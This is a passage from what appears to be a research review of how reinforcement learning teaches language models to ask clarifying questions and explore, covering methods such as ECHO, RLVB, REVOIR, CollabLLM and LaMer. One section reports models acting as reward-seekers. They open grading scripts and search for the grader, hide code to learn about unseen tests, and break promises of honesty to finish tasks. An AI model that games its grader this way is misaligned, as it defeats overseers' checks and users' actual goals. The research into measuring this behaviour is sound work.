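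The two findings can be reconciled because the tasks differ in how much changes between training and testing. Flights, hotels and shop products all require the model to infer what somebody likes from their choices among listed options. A student that goes from films and words to logic circuits faces new hypotheses, new actions and a new kind of answer. Qiu and colleagues' models also never had to choose a question. Together, the experiments suggest that imitation can teach belief updating that works on related tasks, but they provide no evidence that a general skill of asking good questions transfers as well.

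The difference in fine-tuning methods probably does not explain the results. Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, whereas Qiu and colleagues mainly updated the whole model. But Qiu and colleagues also tried LoRA and got similar results.

### The posterior as a reward

Reinforcement learning lets a student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which imitating recordings does not. A computed posterior can also provide a reward after every question instead of only at the end. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested this with a game in which the player must identify a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking about its properties. The main reward for a question is the fraction of the remaining candidates that its answer eliminates. For example, "Is it even?" earns 0.5 as a first question and nothing if the player asks it again.

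This reward depends partly on luck, but on average it is higher for better questions. If a yes-or-no question splits the candidates into fractions p and 1 − p, it eliminates a fraction 2p(1 − p) of them on average. This fraction is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.02 for a guess at one number out of 100.

ECHO resembles GRPO but differs in which actions receive credit. In the version of GRPO that Nath and colleagues used for comparison, the total reward of an episode determines the credit for every question in it, so a useful question and a pointless repetition get the same credit. ECHO runs several attempts at the same puzzle and compares their rewards turn by turn:

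credit for turn t = (rₜ − average rₜ across attempts) / standard deviation of rₜ across attempts

The comparison is imperfect because by the fifth turn, one attempt may have 50 candidates left and another only three. Comparing many questions from the same history would be more accurate but would require far more simulation.

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It found the number in 8% of games before training, 15% after GRPO and 45% after ECHO. The share of its turns that eliminated no candidates was 39% after GRPO and 19% after ECHO. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on the game, found the number in 43% of games.

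ECHO and GRPO used the same rewards, including the fraction of candidates eliminated, so the posterior was available to both, and ECHO's improvement came from giving credit to the right turn. The comparison doesn't show whether a cruder signal for each turn would have worked as well. Another method, AREW, reweights the credit for turns without computing a posterior. ECHO also did much better than GRPO in a second test, a cooperative building game, but the main reward there was progress on the structure, so that result supports turn-level credit more than explicit beliefs.

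Nath and colleagues back their method with a two-part theorem. The first part concerns a task with a string of d hidden bits. The first action reveals the first bit, and after that the player sees the next bit only by repeating the last one revealed. A player who uses the revealed bits always succeeds, while one who knows only the turn number has to guess and succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d), or 1 in 512 for ten bits. This shows that some tasks require using information from earlier turns. Memory-based policies can do this, so the result is not an argument against them.

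The second part concerns credit. Let A be the true advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual choice given the current belief, and let G be the total reward of the episode. Any method that estimates A from G alone has an average squared error of at least

E[Var(A | G)]

Episodes with the same total G can contain both good and bad questions. The best estimate of the advantage from G is its average over those episodes, and the variation around this average remains as error.

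The theorem correctly shows that credit based on an episode's total reward is noisy, which explains why learning might be slow. It does not show that such training converges to the wrong policy. A policy gradient does not need an accurate estimate for every action. In REINFORCE, the errors average out over many episodes, and the expected update still points towards higher total reward. The theorem also does not cover methods that estimate the value of each history separately, as PPO usually does.

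### Rewarding the decision to stop

ECHO mainly rewards gathering information. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on when an agent should stop gathering information and answer. Its method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses a simulator that contains the hidden answer and the rules linking it to the evidence, so the simulator can compute the exact posterior b at every step. A planning program looks ahead from b, compares answering now with gathering more evidence, and gives each action u a probability π*(u | b). The agent's reward for taking u is log π*(u | b), which is strongly negative for actions the planner would almost never take.

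Suppose a red cylinder is under one of four cups and the agent has lifted two of them without finding it. Lifting a third cup earns a reward close to zero. Naming one of the two remaining cups earns about −7.4, even if the guess is right. With an outcome reward, a guess would have a 50% chance of earning 1. An outcome reward also favours lifting another cup on average, but a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-supported answer.

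Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on HiddenGames, a set of hidden-object games. They tested the models on HiddenGames and on two benchmarks not used in training: Pro-Worlds, where the agent explores a large picture through a small window, and RoboQuest, a set of household tasks in simulated kitchens. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 percentage points. With only an outcome reward, GRPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 point and PPO lowered it by 5.1. PPO raised accuracy by 7.9 points when a language model that was given the hidden answer also scored the agent's stated beliefs.

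The outcome-reward baselines trained for at most 50 updates, so their results do not show what longer training would achieve. The training records do show one reason for the poor results. By the end of training, between 19% and 53% of the groups of attempts that GRPO compares contained no success. When every attempt in a group fails, all of them receive the same reward, so comparing them gives no training signal. RLVB compares possible next actions from the same history, and only 2% to 14% of its groups were uninformative in this way.

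In analyzing the trained agents, Sin and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient when the posterior probability of the best answer was at least 95% or, on RoboQuest, when the agent had met all of the task's evidence requirements. They divided the gain in accuracy into a part from answering with more evidence and a part from answering better with the same evidence.

| Benchmark | Answered with sufficient evidence, before training | After RLVB | Gain from more evidence | Gain at the same evidence |
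|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% | 51% | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% | 12% | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
| RoboQuest | 36% | 74% | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

Nearly all the improvement came from the agents stopping later, and they did not learn to look in better places. Each step added about as much evidence as before training, and on HiddenGames they chose one of the planner's best actions 40% of the time, compared with 37% before. The reward helps to explain this. In some of the games, a useless step incurs only a small time penalty, while answering too early loses several points. In others, every new object tested is equally informative, so there is nothing to learn about where to look.

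The models did not form much better beliefs either. Before each action, they wrote down which answers they still considered possible. When the original models listed several answers and the evidence was insufficient, they still named one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, they did so on 2.2% or less. Rewarding the accuracy of the written belief without rewarding the action brought no improvement on HiddenGames and made results worse on the other two benchmarks. These models' main weakness was that they did not act on their beliefs.

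This complicates the case for supplying beliefs. Li and colleagues' film and word students needed help turning answers into a belief. Sin and colleagues' agents needed to learn to wait until their belief justified an answer, and the posterior helped by making the reward for waiting consistent. However, the agents sometimes waited too long. After training, 19% of HiddenGames episodes ended without an answer, up from 7%. An assistant with the same tendency would ask too many questions. Sin and colleagues tested puzzles and household tasks rather than users' goals, so their penalties for stopping early and for carrying on do not reflect how much questions burden a person.

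### The belief as a planner

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged and calculates during the conversation whether to ask the user a question. Users' goals can be anything people can describe, so REVOIR cannot list them all in advance. A language model proposes a handful of interpretations of the request (five in the question-answering test) and scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and these scores serve as the belief about the user's goal.

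The program then generates several questions. For each one, it draws an interpretation from the belief, has a language model play a user with that goal, and updates the belief after the simulated answer. Another prompt estimates how well the best available response would satisfy each interpretation, and the program uses this to estimate how much the assistant could achieve after asking. It subtracts the burden of the question and answer, and asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting immediately. If the user can correct mistakes, the value of acting includes what a correction would reveal.

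This last feature changed the assistant's behaviour as expected. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to ones in which the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting corrections, while all the other methods needed more. With GPT-5.4-mini and ordinary step-by-step prompts, reasoning effort above the "low" setting led to very few clarifications, so longer reasoning did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning goes into writing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

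They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompts included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six points more than an assistant that always asked questions. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, but it used one eleventh as many questions. Its lead over that assistant therefore came from knowing what other users want, while it asked fewer questions because of the calculation.

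BALAR (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) represents beliefs more formally than REVOIR but has a simpler goal. When a patient reports headaches, for example, a language model lists the factors that matter, such as whether the pain is acute, chronic or episodic. It labels each value as likely, neutral or unlikely, and labels the answers a patient might give in each case the same way. An ordinary program turns the labels into probabilities, applies Bayes' rule and selects the question with the highest expected information gain. Unlike REVOIR, BALAR does not account for whether the information is worth the user's time.

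If the remaining questions cannot reduce the uncertainty enough in the rounds left, BALAR adds a new factor and writes questions about it. In one comparison on a medical benchmark, it chose the right diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 59% when it could not add factors and 52% when it picked questions at random.

Echarghaoui and colleagues also used BALAR as a teacher, so that a smaller model could ask questions without running the whole calculation. Llama-3.1-8B questioned simulated patients, and a separate, unchanged model made diagnoses from the transcripts. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.9% after Llama was trained to imitate BALAR, and to 75.6% after further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reducing uncertainty about the diagnosis. Because the diagnosing model stayed the same, these gains reflect more informative questions.

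### What an exact posterior requires

To compute an exact posterior, a designer needs a complete list of hypotheses, a prior over them, and a model of how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. The designer can get all three from the rules of a puzzle, but has no such source when a person asks for help with a wedding speech or a move abroad.

The first danger is that the true goal is missing from the list. Return to the assistant that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and believes that answers are correct 90% of the time with independent errors. Suppose that the user actually wants C and twice answers "B" because it is the closest option. The assistant's belief in B rises to

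(0.3 × 0.9²) / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1²) = 0.243 / 0.250 = 0.97

The posterior now assigns almost all its probability to something false, and further answers can't correct it because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. A trainer who used this posterior as a reward would reward the model for stopping here.

A wrong model of the answers can do damage even when the list is complete. Suppose users answer correctly only 60% of the time, but the assistant still assumes 90%. After hearing "B", it assigns B a probability of 0.79 and acts accordingly, although the correct probability is 0.18/0.46, or 0.39. If it always asks and follows the answer, it succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 70% if it guesses A without asking.

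Qiu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. Accuracy fell for every assistant, but the fine-tuned language models did better with these participants than the exact Bayesian program used to train them. The program was optimal for the simulated users it assumed, while the models seem to have been more robust to less consistent users.

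REVOIR and BALAR reduce the problem by proposing new hypotheses during the conversation, but they no longer have an exact posterior. A language model supplies the hypotheses, the probabilities and the simulated answers, and in tests of in-context learning such judgments have often departed from Bayes' rule. The calculations may therefore be correct but based on poor estimates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR performs reasonably well when its internal model of the user is inaccurate, but its test users were also simulated by language models.

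Training on reward alone avoids only some of these requirements. It needs no written list of goals, but if the users in training always answer carefully, the policy will rely too heavily on careless users' answers. With an explicit belief, a designer can at least inspect and correct the assumptions.

### Whether these policies are still implicitly Bayesian

When REVOIR and BALAR run as planners, a program uses an explicit posterior to choose actions, so they are not implicitly Bayesian. The student that writes down its belief before each action also has an explicit belief, though it produces that belief itself.

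The students that learned only actions are better candidates. On circuits, the action-only student of Li and colleagues asked one of the most informative questions on 95% of its turns without writing down any probabilities. This is evidence about its choices, but not about its internal computation. It is also evidence of efficient information seeking, which is less than Bayes-adaptive behaviour because the student never had to decide whether a question was worth asking. Policies trained with ECHO have the same limitation, and Nath and colleagues allow the prompt to include a summary of the remaining hypotheses, which would supply part of the belief. RLVB comes closer to Bayes-adaptive behaviour in deciding when to stop, but its agents still choose evidence far less well than the planner that scored them.

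The claim about policy gradients is as much about where Bayesian behaviour comes from as whether it appears. ECHO and RLVB both train with policy gradients and improve information seeking, so the optimiser can find better policies when each action receives a clear signal. But in the number game and the cup task, that signal came from a posterior that somebody else had computed. These results show that language models can learn parts of Bayesian behaviour, but not whether they would learn them from the final outcome alone.

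## Whether the training of language models rewards learning the user's goal

A trainer who can compute a posterior can reward information seeking directly. Most language models train without one, so whether they learn to find out what a user wants depends on what their ordinary training rewards. The proof that the best memory-based policy is Bayes-adaptive holds for any task distribution, including those in which the best policy never asks anything. To conclude that training favours an assistant that asks when it should, we need four premises about that training:

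1. The same request hides different goals in different episodes.
2. The reward depends on the goal that the user really has.
3. The model can ask a question and receive the answer before the episode ends.
4. A question costs less than it is worth.

### What happens when a premise fails

In the earlier example, 70% of users want A, the rest want B, and a question with 90% reliable answers is worth 0.20.

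Training rewards learning the user's goal only if users who send the same request have different goals. If everyone who sends a given request wants A, the policy earns a reward of 1 by guessing A, and asking a question gains nothing. Training on many different tasks is not enough if each request fully specifies its task.

The reward can also be independent of the user's goal. Suppose the trainer scores every reply against a reference answer written for the most common reading of the request, A. Guessing A then earns a reward of 1 in every episode, even though it is wrong for 30% of users. The best action is the same however the user would answer a clarifying question, so the value of information is zero.

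If the episode ends with the model's first message, a question brings only its cost, as in the assistance game.

The reward can make a policy ask too few questions or too many. A length penalty above 0.20 outweighs the benefit of asking this question. If a grader gives a bonus for engaging the user, the policy learns to ask questions whose answers change nothing.

### Tasks that leave nothing to ask

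Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. The reward is reliable, but the request normally contains everything the checker needs, so the model doesn't have to infer which of several goals the user has. A hard maths problem leaves the model uncertain only about what follows from the information it already has. It can reduce that uncertainty by thinking, and no user has information that it lacks.

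In principle, a few ambiguous tasks in the mixture would be enough, because the ideal policy recognises them and asks only there. But a policy that can't yet tell ambiguous tasks from fully specified ones has to treat them alike. Suppose a question reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking raises the average reward from 0.70 to 0.80 on the ambiguous request in the example, but lowers it from 1 to 0.9 on a fully specified task. The gain and the loss cancel when half the tasks are ambiguous. If fewer are, training pushes this policy to stop asking altogether, and it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn when asking helps.

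### Ratings of a single reply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with people comparing possible next replies to a conversation. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is why assistants so often guess what a user means. A rater sees a clarifying question but not the answer it would have led to, and may prefer a complete reply that rests on a guess to an incomplete one that asks. In their example, a request contains the word "football", and both GPT-4 and Gemini assume one of the word's two meanings.

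Single-turn ratings can still reward a question, but they do so based on the rater's guess at its benefit rather than the actual benefit. A thoughtful rater might guess well. But raters have their own goals, and one who wants A sees a reply that does A as perfect and a question as a delay. If 70% of raters want A, a majority vote favours guessing A, even if that satisfies 70% of users and asking would satisfy 90%.

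### Scoring a question by the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi let the conversation continue before anyone judges it. Their data consist of search queries to which several annotators gave different answers, so a single query stands for k users with k expected answers. A model plays each user and replies to the clarifying question, and the assistant then gives that user a final answer. The two kinds of reply receive the scores

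question: (1/k) Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)  direct answer: (1/k) Σᵢ EM(ŷ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the answer user i expects and EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The assistant can tailor ŷᵢ to each user's reply, while the direct answer ŷ is the same for everyone. The difference between the scores is the value of information for this group of users. The language model then trains to prefer the reply with the higher score.

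This scheme meets the first three premises and includes a crude penalty for asking questions. The direct answer wins ties, so a question must help more users than it hurts to be preferred. But the ranking records only which reply is better, not by how much. A question that raises the success rate by one percentage point ranks above a direct answer, just like one that raises it by 40 points, although a user would probably find only the second worth answering.

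The tests used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Compared with training on single-turn preferences, the method improved F1, a measure of how well the final answers match those that users expected, by 4–5%, and improved the models' judgment of when to ask by 3%. These gains are modest, but differences between the methods for asking questions can be attributed to the questions, because the same separate model wrote the final answer after every clarifying question. The answering model had already learned to use clarifications, which avoids the trap in the two-parameter model.

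Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the same idea to longer conversations and to tasks other than factual questions. Let g be the user's hidden goal, t the conversation so far and m the model's next message. The reward for m is

MR(m | t, g) = E[ R*(t, m, future turns | g) ]

The expectation is over ways the conversation might go on. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who pursues g, and the training program simulates a limited number of further turns and averages the results. This is an estimate of the message's long-term value, much like the Q-values in the derivation of Bayes-adaptive behaviour. The score of a whole conversation is

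R* = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score

The token count covers what the user reads and writes, so λ sets the penalty for asking a question. The last term is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how engaging or interactive the conversation was.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to help simulated users with three tasks: writing a document whose target was an existing article, programming, and solving maths problems. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and two trained versions. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

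| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document: similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Document: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 78 | 92 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 41 | 52 |
| Maths: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 52 | 60 |

The trained models also produced fewer tokens per conversation than the original. On documents, looking ahead at simulated turns did better than applying the same reward to the conversation as it stood after the reply. This comparison is the most relevant to the transfer argument because it changes only whether a message's consequences count toward the reward. In a study with 201 people, participants were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

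The large rise in interactivity is weaker evidence of information seeking, because training rewarded interactivity directly. A question can earn part of the judge's score even if its answer is useless. The version that the judge rated most interactive on documents and code did not perform best on those tasks. The token penalty also stops growing once it reaches 1, so in a long enough conversation further questions add no penalty. CollabLLM shows that rewarding later turns can improve the outcome for the user, but its policy is optimal for a combination of the user's goal and the judge's interactivity score.

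### Whether ordinary reinforcement learning rewards exploring

Both repairs change what the reward measures but keep the usual training algorithms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, see a problem in the usual formulation of reinforcement learning itself. They study mathematical reasoning, where exploring means trying a line of thought, abandoning it and returning to an earlier step.

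The argument concerns a Markovian policy, which chooses its action from the current state alone. If the task is known, that state contains everything relevant. A wrong step followed by a correction leads to the same answer as the right step but takes longer, so it can't have a higher value. A policy that has memorised the training answers and gives them immediately is therefore optimal. During training, the policy explores by trying different answers in different episodes, but the finished policy isn't rewarded for exploring within an episode.

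They illustrate how much this can matter with a branching tree that has four possible answers at its ends, each equally likely to be right. Reaching the right answer earns a reward of 1. A Markovian policy takes the same branch whenever it returns to the same junction, so it only ever reaches one end and earns 1/4 on average. A Bayes-adaptive policy rules out each wrong answer it reaches until it finds the right one, so it earns 1. In a tree of depth d, the Markovian policy earns 1/2^(d−1) on average, so the ratio between the two rewards grows exponentially with depth.

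Most of this gap disappears for a language model, because its context contains every step it has already tried, so it need not take the same branch twice. In the tree, where reaching the right end earns the reward immediately, a policy that only remembered its route could visit all four ends and earn a reward of 1 without any beliefs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one can treat the model's chain of thought as the state, but point out that it still lacks the record of rewards. This matters when rewards are the only evidence, as when a model works alone on a maths problem and has no outside sign that its approach is failing. In a conversation, however, the user's reply appears in the context, so the model can act on it without seeing any reward.

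The point about memorised answers holds whether or not the policy has memory. If each training prompt has one right answer, the best policy gives it immediately, however much history it can read. But when users with different goals send the same prompt, there is no single answer to memorise, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the full conversation gives the best policy a reason to ask. The argument therefore describes training on fully specified tasks well, but it is not a general objection to using policy gradients to train policies with memory.

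The paper's method, BARL, adds the missing uncertainty. It samples several candidate answers to each problem and treats each as a hypothesis about the task. It weights the value of every reasoning step by its belief in these hypotheses, and lowers a hypothesis's weight when the rewards differ from those the hypothesis predicts. In a small test where the agent had to repeat a symbol from the prompt three times, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training symbols and failed on new ones, while one trained with BARL learned to try another strategy after a failure. On maths benchmarks, BARL beat GRPO and used up to 50% fewer tokens. How often a model visibly reconsidered did not correlate strongly with how well it did, so the frequency of reconsidering is a poor measure of useful exploration.

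### Reward across several attempts

LaMer, the method of Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, stays closer to the original meta-reinforcement learning experiments. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and keeps a memory of earlier ones. After a failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the reward of the next attempt trains this reflection too. For an action at step t of attempt n, the return is

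Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the current attempt, and g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the whole reward of a later attempt m. As in RL², an early failure can earn credit for a later success.

The discount γ, normally 0.6, determines how much reward an agent loses by delaying success to explore. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a wasted first attempt would reveal enough to guarantee success on the second. This plan is worth 0.6. An agent that instead made up to three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would average about 0.48, so exploring is better. If each attempt had a 50% chance, the agent would average about 0.70 and should keep trying rather than explore.

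Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). They compared it with the best model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same number of attempts per update.

| Success rate (%) | Ordinary RL, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
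| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer gained about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on Minesweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, swapping the last two.) On Minesweeper and Webshop, it did worse on the first attempt and much better later, as we would expect from an agent that gives up reward for information. But in Sokoban the player can see everything, so the gain there must come from something else, such as learning from planning mistakes. This may also explain some of the gain on the other two tasks.

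When LaMer's memory held only the record of earlier attempts, without the written reflections, success on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding later attempts was therefore not enough on Sokoban without help in using the experience from earlier ones. With only the reflections, LaMer did better than with both, reaching 80.5% on Minesweeper. This result resembles that of the students who solved more word puzzles once they wrote down their beliefs, although a summary in words is not a posterior.

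LaMer kept its lead on harder versions of two games, but the lead shrank to 10 points with the most boxes in Sokoban and 5 with the most mines in Minesweeper. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested them on two others. Agents trained with LaMer succeeded at cooling an object and putting it away 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For finding and placing two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

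All these tests concern learning about an environment, not about a user's wishes. The agent is given the goal and has to discover where the mines are or what the shop sells. The game also resets after a failed attempt, so the failure harms nobody, whereas a user can't so easily undo an assistant's mistake in booking a flight. LaMer shows that policy-gradient training can reward exploration in a language model if the return includes rewards from later attempts. To reward an assistant for learning its user's goal, training would need a return that includes later turns of the conversation and a reward that depends on what the user wants.

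### Inferring the grader instead of the user

The derivation of Bayes-adaptive behaviour assumed only that the reward depends on the hidden task θ. In practice the reward comes from a grader, which may be a set of tests, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Training therefore rewards a policy for inferring what the grader rewards, and for inferring what the user wants only if that helps to predict the grader's reward.

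Suppose the grader rewards the user's goal in 90% of episodes and A in the other 10%, and the model can open a file that shows which action will earn the reward. Opening the file and taking that action earns a reward of 1. Asking the user and following the answer earns about 0.88, before any penalty for asking. The policy that earns the most reward therefore opens the file and never asks. During training, 97% of users get what they want under this policy, compared with 90% if the model had asked. After training, the file is no longer available, and the policy has not been trained to ask.

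*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through unintended actions. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. The model could cheat on its unit tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice.

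When the grader and the user want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and one that serves the user behave identically. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on synthetic articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, such as list comprehensions instead of for-loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

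R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

A positive difference means that the model favors the grader's preference over the user's. The team used log-odds instead of plain rates for most comparisons. The grader and user must have opposing preferences because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same. A model that wrote comprehensions might then have been trying to please the user. To check the method, the team applied it to models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right one each time on a set of short Python tasks.

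They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run, while its preferences between other parties changed little. In a more direct test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

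| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The difference between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents mention honesty so often that they may have made the model more honest overall. In another test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 points towards the grader's preference, and a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted an average of 86 points.

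These experiments planted a belief in a model and measured whether the model acted on it. They do not show how well a model can infer the grader's preferences from clues during a task, as a Bayes-adaptive policy would. But Højmark and colleagues also report models seeking such clues about the grader, which is the hidden variable in these tasks. Checkpoints of o3 searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of samples on some tests. In an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it could not see.

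In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. One negative result on a different model does not refute the finding for o3, but it suggests that training on checkable tasks is not sufficient to produce reward-seeking.

### Why training might favour the grader

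Researchers have begun to describe mathematically which habits spread during reinforcement learning. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by 1 + η(R − R̄), where R is its reward, R̄ is the average reward and η is a small step size. If s measures some trait of the output, its average changes by

Δ E[s] = η · Cov(s, R)

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if it correlates with reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on small language models and illustrates it with a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. In that policy, GRPO made traits more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively.

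Suppose that a policy serves the user in half its episodes and the grader in the other half. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, both strategies earn the same reward, the covariance is zero, and training favours neither. If the grader is wrong in 5% of episodes, serving the grader earns 1 on average and serving the user earns 0.95. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125 in favour of the grader. Even a small disagreement therefore pushes the policy toward serving the grader throughout training. Correcting the grader's errors removes this push but doesn't create one toward serving the user.

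Variety in training may also matter. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of when reasoning about reward should win out over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make it dominate even if it was very rare at the start. A numerical example shows why this might happen. If training has 100 episodes for each of 100 kinds of task, a habit specific to one kind can improve in only 100 episodes, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can improve in all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several training set-ups and hopes such measurements will help test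 arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

If variety does favour reward-seeking, this is a problem for the transfer argument, which also relies on variety. A policy learns to ask because users who send the same request want different things. If the reward always depends on the user's goal in the same way, the variety is in the users, and the policy has little to work out about the grader. But if the tests and judges also vary widely across tasks, the policy has to adapt to them too, and opening a grading script may be a quicker way to do that than asking the user.

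## What outcome rewards teach language models about seeking information

When the reward depends on the user's goal, asking good questions can increase it, but training may still fail to teach a model to ask them. Several groups have tested this by training language models on tasks that require asking questions or exploring. The models have 2 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the training used PPO or GRPO. Some of the rewards depend only on how well the model does the task, while others add a bonus for asking a question, for asking a good one, or for copying an algorithm that explores well.

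### Higher reward without better questions

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide information seeking into action selection, which is choosing what to ask, and belief tracking, which is revising one's view after the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO and an outcome reward on two tasks, and measured the two skills separately.

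In preference estimation, an agent has to work out the hidden weights that a simulated user gives to the attributes of some items. In each round, the agent picks a few attributes and two items, and learns which item the user prefers on those attributes. A comparison is informative only if each item beats the other on some attribute. If one hotel is both cheaper and closer than another, the user's choice doesn't show whether price or distance matters more. Zou and colleagues recorded how often the agent's comparisons were informative and how much closer each answer brought the agent's estimate to the true weights.

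In the other task, MediQ, the agent reads a short medical case and a multiple-choice question, then interviews a simulated patient before choosing an answer. The measures were how many new clinical facts each of the agent's questions brought out, and how far the agent's confidence in the right answer exceeded its confidence in the best alternative.

The reward rose during training on both tasks, but belief tracking improved only a little, and the questions became no more informative or even got worse. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking and also saw it with GRPO.

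They then kept the questions and answers the same but changed what updated the belief. Informative questions were much more reliably associated with higher reward when a hand-written rule or a frontier model did the updating than when the trained model did. The informative questions had been useful, but the trained model used the answers so poorly that the reward hardly reflected this.

To see how much the trained model relied on patients' answers, the team replaced every answer with "Unknown". Accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.50% before training and from 61.00% to 55.50% after it. The trained model lost about half as much accuracy as the original, and it did better without answers than the original had done with them. Training raised accuracy by about 20 points with answers and by 25 points without them, so the improvement came from choosing better answers based on the case description, not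 from better interviewing. The trained model also stuck more closely to its first judgment, with a consistency score that rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

A model that can answer from the description needs the patient less, so we would expect a somewhat smaller drop even from an ideal agent. But at 61% accuracy, the model still made many errors that the patient's answers could have corrected. The figures are best compared only with each other, because 61.00 matches neither of the paper's main MediQ scores for plain PPO (50.50 with Qwen2.5-7B and 63.50 with Llama-3.1-8B).

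### How each skill limits the other

Zou and colleagues also give a theorem about agents that are poor at both skills. Let I be the average rise in the probability of the true answer if an exact Bayesian heard the replies to the agent's questions. Let C be the average total of the upward steps in the agent's own belief in the true answer. For a small training step of size η, the theorem bounds the improvement in each:

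increase in I ≤ η · α · C

increase in C ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

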